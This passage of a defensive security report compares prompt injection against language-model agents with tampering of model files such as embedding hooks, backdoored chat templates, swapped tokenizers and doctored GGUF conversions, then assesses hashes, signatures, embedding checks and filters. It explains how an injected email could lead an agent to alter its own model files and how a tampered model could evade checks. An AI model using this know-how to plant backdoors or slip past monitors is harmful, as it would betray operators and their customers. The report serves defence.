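The most important omission may be how long each attack lasts. A successful injection usually affects one reply, but a tampered model can affect every later request that meets its condition. Suppose the shop puts one of its 20 downloads into service for a year, and a malicious template would react to 1 in 100 emails without anyone noticing. If that download is tampered, 1,000 replies are affected. At the GGUF rate, the expected number is

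1,000 × 5 / 226,310 ≈ 0.02 affected replies a year

which is within the range of 0.01 to 0.1 for injection. At the rate for all repositories it is only about 0.0015. So the two attacks may do similar amounts of expected damage even though one is much rarer. A template that reacted to more emails would affect more replies, but staff would probably also discover it sooner.

### When the order reverses

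Now suppose the shop stops sending emails to the model and closes the chat window. Only staff use it, to write product descriptions from the shop's own stock list. They still try 20 models a year, but all are unofficial GGUF conversions that nobody checks.

With no outside text, the expected number of injections by outsiders is zero. The expected number of tampered loads is still 0.0004 a year at the general GGUF rate. If the staff prefer models without refusals, the rate might be about 1 in 1,300, which raises the expected number to 0.015 a year, or one every 65 years. That is as high as the lower estimates for injection in the original shop. The known attacks would also be more likely to work here, because a staff member who runs a model on their own computer has the file that the Mir2k command looks for.

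The reversal holds only if almost no outside text reaches the model. Product descriptions often come from suppliers, and staff may paste in customer reviews or search results. If 1,000 such documents reached the model each year, the earlier assumptions would give 0.0001 to 0.001 successful injections a year, and the two attacks would again be about equally frequent.

This version of the shop has more reason to worry about tampered files in general, but not much more about SEP or ETTA, because its staff have little use for answers that the original model would refuse to give. A malicious file is more likely to hurt them by stealing passwords or putting false claims into the descriptions.

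### Using one attack to carry out the other

An attacker could combine prompt injection with altering the model's files. MITRE D3FEND's *LLM Prompt Injection* describes injection as a possible foothold for the later steps of an attack. The original shop's model can only look up orders and reply, so an injected email can do little. If the developers later let the model save files, and it can write to the folder that holds its own model files, an injected email could cause it to alter one of them. The change would take effect when the server next loaded that file.

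The attacker would then have used text access to gain file access. Deleting the email would not restore the altered file, which could affect customers who had nothing to do with the email. An investigator who found the altered file might also blame the model's publisher.

A chat template is easier for an agent to alter than an embedding table. Düzgün notes that models in the safetensors and PyTorch formats usually keep the template in a separate configuration or template file, so an agent could change it with an ordinary text editor. To edit an embedding row, the agent would normally have to run a program that overwrites the right numbers in a file of many gigabytes. An agent that can run such a program already gives the attacker code execution, at least with the agent's own permissions.

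This path could produce more tampered loads than the hub does. Suppose the agent can write to the model's folder and one in ten successful injections alters a file there, which is another assumed number. The shop would then expect 0.001 to 0.01 tampered loads a year from emails, compared with 0.0004 from downloads. Preventing the agent from writing to that folder would remove most of this risk, whatever the true numbers are.

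The attacks can also work in the opposite order. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Supply Chain Compromise* notes that an attacker who has compromised a component sometimes needs secondary access to finish the attack. The publisher of a model with a hidden trigger could get that access by emailing the trigger to the shop. The email might contain nothing a filter would recognise as an instruction, because the instruction is already in the template.

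Such a publisher would rarely know which companies had loaded the file, but could easily email many companies. For the shop, this combination is still much less likely than a plain injection, because it requires a tampered download as well as a malicious email. It is more plausible if the attacker is targeting a particular company and already knows, perhaps from a job advertisement or a former employee, which conversion of which model the company runs.

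## Checking a downloaded model and limiting what gets through

An operator can rule out most of the file-based attacks before loading a model. The order of the checks matters because hashes and signatures are useful only once the operator has decided whose model and which version they want.

| Check | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Download from the original developer's account | Imitations and altered unofficial copies | A stolen account, a breach of the hub, a dishonest developer |
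| Fix the exact version | Later changes to the repository | Anything already in that version |
| Compare the hashes of all files | Changes made after someone recorded the hashes | Files that were malicious from the start, altered software outside the folder |
| Verify a signature | Replacement of signed files by anyone without the signer's credentials | A dishonest signer, stolen credentials, files that the signature doesn't cover |
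| Refuse custom code and pickle files | Hooks and malware that arrive with the model | Altered weights, graphs, tokenizers and templates, altered libraries |
| Compare the template and tokenizer with the originals | Hidden instructions and swapped words | Altered weights, graphs and code |

None of these checks covers a server that accepts ready-made vectors. The operator closes that route by leaving the option off.

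### Publisher and version

It is safer to find a developer's account on a hub through the developer's own website than through the hub's search results or trending list. But many people may be able to change the models in that account. According to *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023), any member of a Hugging Face organisation with write permission could modify every model the organisation owned, so an attacker could need only one stolen login to alter any of them.

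A repository's name normally leads to its newest version. Each version also has a commit identifier, a long code that refers to one state of all the files, and most loading software can request a version by this code. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, warns that a version label on a hub, such as "main", can later point to different files, so the operator should use the full identifier instead. Staying on the original version of a Mir2k model, for example, would have kept out the later malicious template but not the trojan. Staying on one version also keeps out genuine repairs, so the operator has to check each update as if it were a new download.

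### What a matching hash proves

Changing one number in one embedding row changes the weights file's hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash, the type in common use. A match is therefore strong evidence that two files are identical. But it is no evidence that the publisher is honest, because if the publisher uploads a file with an altered embedding table and lists that file's hash, the operator will still find a match.

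Yuan and colleagues recommend hash checks to detect the files that SEP needs. This works if the hashes come from the original developer and the operator also compares the list of files. The list matters because an attacker can put the hook in an extra script, and every file the developer released may still match its hash.

Schulz and colleagues point out that a checksum of the weights would miss ShadowLogic, so they recommend hashing the complete graph. They also propose a public registry of hashes for verified releases, which would help operators who download a graph file that somebody else exported. Zhang and colleagues would also hash library files, which would cover an altered Python package. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that current methods check the model but not the whole environment in which it runs.

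The check adds very little time if the hash is calculated during the download. In Kliukovkin's test, downloading 140 gigabytes, about the size of a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter, took 37 minutes. Calculating the hash during the download added less than 0.1% to that time, while reading the files again afterwards to calculate it added 53%.

A check during the download can't detect a later change on the operator's disk. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, therefore recommends checking again just before the model loads. The operator can also make the model's folder read-only for the process that serves the model, so that fewer programs can change it.

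### Signatures, and how many publishers use them

A signature connects a model's file hashes to the signer's identity. The signer lists each file's hash in a manifest and signs the manifest. The user verifies the signature, recalculates the hashes and compares them with the list. CoSAI recommends one manifest for the whole model, but many publishers sign only some of the files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that uses templates and other files outside the signature, and explains that signing and verifying the complete release would prevent it.

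The main standard is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced software that signs models of any format or size, using either ordinary keys and certificates or Sigstore, a service that links signatures to online identities. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that users must name the identity they expect when verifying a Sigstore signature. Otherwise an impostor could pass the check with a valid signature in their own name.

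Adoption of model signing is uneven. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF reports that it has integrated the standard into Google's Kaggle, and describes a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. But a signature protects only those who verify it, and Kliukovkin wrote in July 2026 that enforcing verification when a server downloads a model was still manual.

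The 2023 study of model reuse counted a different kind of signature on Hugging Face, one on changes to a repository. It found such signatures in 132 of 63,182 repositories, or 0.21%. There seems to be no comparable figure for 2026. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) adds that Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, so outsiders had to rely on the site's own check of whether a signature was valid. An operator who downloads from Hugging Face should be prepared to find no signature.

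Model signing eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model only if the user verifies the signature and the manifest covers every file the user loads, so CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates this risk is too strong. Kliukovkin also describes how an attacker who controls the storage can get past a careless check by supplying an older version, or a different model, with a genuine signature from the same developer. The operator should therefore specify the model and version they expect as well as the signer. Even then, the operator can tell from the signature who released the files, but not what that person intended.

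### Why converted files are harder to check

A developer's signature on the original weights doesn't cover a GGUF conversion made by someone else. The converter can sign the new file, but that only proves who made it. To confirm that the conversion is faithful, someone has to repeat the process and get exactly the same file.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Of the 198 that contained a model file they could assess, none recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion, partly because GGUF has no standard place to record how the conversion software was built. In a trial with eight files from one publisher, they could reproduce one from the published information. After they worked out a compiler setting and the precision used for each part of the model, they could reproduce seven.

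If an exact match is impossible, the operator might look for differences too large to be rounding errors, but Liu and Tsai showed that a harmful edit to an embedding row can pass for an ordinary conversion difference. They edited one token's row in a small Qwen model in steps so small that all three of their statistical measures missed the change. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The edit worked on two of three test sentences. It relied on the model's shared input and output tables to make a word more likely in the output, and did not remove refusals.

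The simplest solution is to download the developer's original weights, check them and convert them oneself, which avoids having to trust an unknown converter. This doesn't help if the original weights were prepared to misbehave after conversion, as in *Mind the Gap*, but that attack requires a dishonest source for the originals.

### Code, templates and tokenizers

Refusing custom code prevents a repository from attaching a hook when the model loads, as long as the operator also doesn't run any scripts supplied with it. Only a small share of all repositories need custom code, but Li and colleagues found that nearly half of the top 60 text-generation models on Hugging Face do, so the rule is more restrictive than the overall share suggests. An operator who wants one of these models can look for a version that the standard library supports, or isolate the custom code as untrusted software.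 Refusing pickle files is much less restrictive when the repository also has a safetensors copy.

The chat template is short enough to read, but comparing it with the developer's original is more reliable. Test conversations could easily miss a trigger. If there is no original, the operator should look for instructions written in ordinary sentences and for conditions that search the user's message for particular words. A template that mainly arranges messages has little need for either.

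Nobody can reliably check 32,000 vocabulary entries by eye, so a program has to compare the tokenizer files. Converting text to tokens and back would not reveal a swap. If the attacker exchanges the numbers for "deny" and "allow", the text still comes back unchanged, because the tokenizer uses the same altered list in both directions.

### Comparing embeddings with the table

An operator can also check the embedding step while the model runs. In a standard text model, the vector that enters the first decoder layer should be the table row for its token, multiplied by a constant if the architecture specifies one. Llama 2 uses the row as it is, while Gemma models multiply it by the square root of the vector's length in dimensions. A trusted program can look up the row itself and calculate

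d_i = the largest absolute difference between e_i and s · E[x_i]

where s is the constant. Suppose a model has vectors of four numbers and s = 2, and the row for a token is (0.20, −0.50, 0.10, 0.40). An attacker's hook has changed one number:

| | Number 1 | Number 2 | Number 3 | Number 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected vector | 0.40 | −1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Received vector | 0.40 | −1.00 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
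| Difference | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

Here d = 0.75, so a program that allows 0.001 for rounding rejects the request. The largest difference is a better measure than the average because SEP changes only one number per token. In a vector of 4,096 numbers, the same change would raise the average difference by only 0.75 / 4,096 ≈ 0.0002, which is below the limit.

The calculation takes very little time compared with running the decoder layers. The program needs token numbers from a trusted tokenizer, and it has to read the vectors as late as possible. PyTorch runs a layer's hooks in the order they were attached, so a check attached before the attacker's hook would read the vectors before that hook changes them.

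The check does not detect an edit to the embedding table, because the expected and received vectors both contain it. The operator can take the expected vectors from the developer's verified release instead, but comparing file hashes would already have revealed the edit. The check also does not detect an altered tokenizer or template, since every vector is still a genuine row of the table.

A more basic problem is that SEP and ETTA require code execution, and an attacker who can run code may also control the check. Their program could report a difference of zero, or pass the correct vectors to the check and different ones to the decoder layers. Running the check in a separate process doesn't help if it still gets its vectors from the suspect process. The comparison should catch SEP and ETTA as published, but would probably miss a version written to evade it.

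Changes in later layers, such as ShadowLogic's, leave the first vectors untouched. An operator who has trusted code for the model could detect these changes by running the same weights with the trusted code and the suspect code, then comparing the scores for the next token. But the operator can also avoid the suspect code altogether by serving the model with the trusted code.

This check doesn't work for images. In a vision-language model, another neural network calculates vectors from the pixels, so there is no table row to compare them with. The checker would have to run its own trusted copy of that network. Virtual tokens from an adapter and vectors sent by a client also have no table row, even when they are legitimate.

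### What the authors of SEP and ETTA propose

Neither paper tested the new defences it suggests. Both teams did test existing ones, including safety fine-tuning, which reduced the success rates but did not stop the attacks.

Yuan and colleagues suggest replacing each suspicious vector with the row of the embedding table closest to it in angle. They expect this to recover the original word because SEP's changes are small. Their own experiments on Llama 2 cast some doubt on that, because altering only the dangerous words in requests had little effect with changes of up to 3 but made harmful answers much more common with changes of up to 30.

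A large enough change to a vector can make the defence restore the wrong word. Suppose, for simplicity, that all rows have length 1 and the attacker adds 20 to one number of a vector. The nearest row is then the one with the highest dot product with the altered vector. If the original row has 0.01 in that position, its score is 1 + 20 × 0.01 = 1.2. An unrelated row with 0.07 there scores 20 × 0.07 = 1.4, so the defence would choose that row instead. A program that has the token number can restore the exact row without searching for the nearest one.

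They also suggest adding random noise to disrupt the attacker's carefully chosen change. They cite RESTA, an existing defence that adds noise to embeddings and combines the results, but they did not test it against SEP. Noise of the wrong size might cause a harmful answer to an unaltered request, since they found that changes to many different dimensions could produce harmful answers.

Zhang and colleagues propose normalising the embeddings by subtracting the average embedding ē of harmless text and scaling the result to length 1:

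normalised embedding = (e − ē) / ‖e − ē‖

Zhang and colleagues hope that normalising the embedding vectors would break up the pattern of toxic words that ETTA uses. However, normalising doesn't remove the attacker's change from e, and an attacker who knows about it could fit the change to the normalised vectors. The decoder layers would also need further training to handle normalised vectors, because they learned from the original ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that both the protection and the effect on normal performance need testing.

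Yuan and colleagues also suggest detecting hooks, which is easier to put into practice because PyTorch records the hooks on each layer. A monitor could flag any that the operator didn't attach. But the publisher's own model class can add numbers to the embeddings in its ordinary code, without a hook, which the monitor would miss.

Zhang and colleagues also mention hardware enclaves, protected areas of a processor that can prove which program they are running. An enclave could stop someone from altering an approved program on the server, but it would also protect the attacker's code if the program already contained it when the operator approved it.

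### Filters, permissions and network access

A filter that reads the model's answers doesn't depend on knowing how the attacker altered the model. Zhang and colleagues concede that ETTA can't get around such a filter, because the harmful answer still appears as text. The filter should run in a separate process and use a model from a different source, so that one bad download doesn't compromise both models.

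A filter on incoming requests may also work well against SEP and ETTA. These attacks leave the user's words unchanged, so the filter receives a plainly harmful question, which a text jailbreak would usually disguise. The filter would be much less useful if the client sent vectors instead of text.

Neither filter defends well against an injection that asks for something ordinary. In the online shop example, a reply with a customer's address looks harmless unless the filter has a record of who asked for it. A better check compares the owner of the order with the person who will receive the reply. Software can do this without a language model, and the check gives the same protection whether an injected email or an altered model caused the mistake.

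The shop can prevent the same leak earlier by restricting the order tool. If the tool takes the customer's identity from a verified login and returns only that customer's orders, the model can't look up anyone else's. The shop could also require a member of staff to approve refunds above a small amount. These rules and the tools' passwords need to be in a separate process, where any code hidden in the model can't access them.

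Cutting off the model process from the network stops malicious code from sending data directly to its author. It also limits what a prompt-injected agent can do when it runs commands in the same isolated environment. Both attackers can still use approved tools, such as one that sends email. The model's answers also still reach users, and Li and colleagues used this route to get secrets out of a model trained offline.

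Several of the other measures help against only one of the two attacks:

| Measure | Effect on embedding manipulation | Effect on prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Version, hash and signature checks | Can reveal altered files | None |
| Refusing custom code and pickle files | Blocks hooks that arrive with the model | None |
| Comparing embeddings with the table | Catches hooks that don't interfere with the check | None, because injected words have genuine embeddings |
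| Telling the model to treat outside text as data | None | Reduces success on many models |
| Scanning emails and documents for instructions | None | Catches some attempts |
| Keeping strangers' text away from the model | None, unless the attack needs a trigger from outside | Removes the route |
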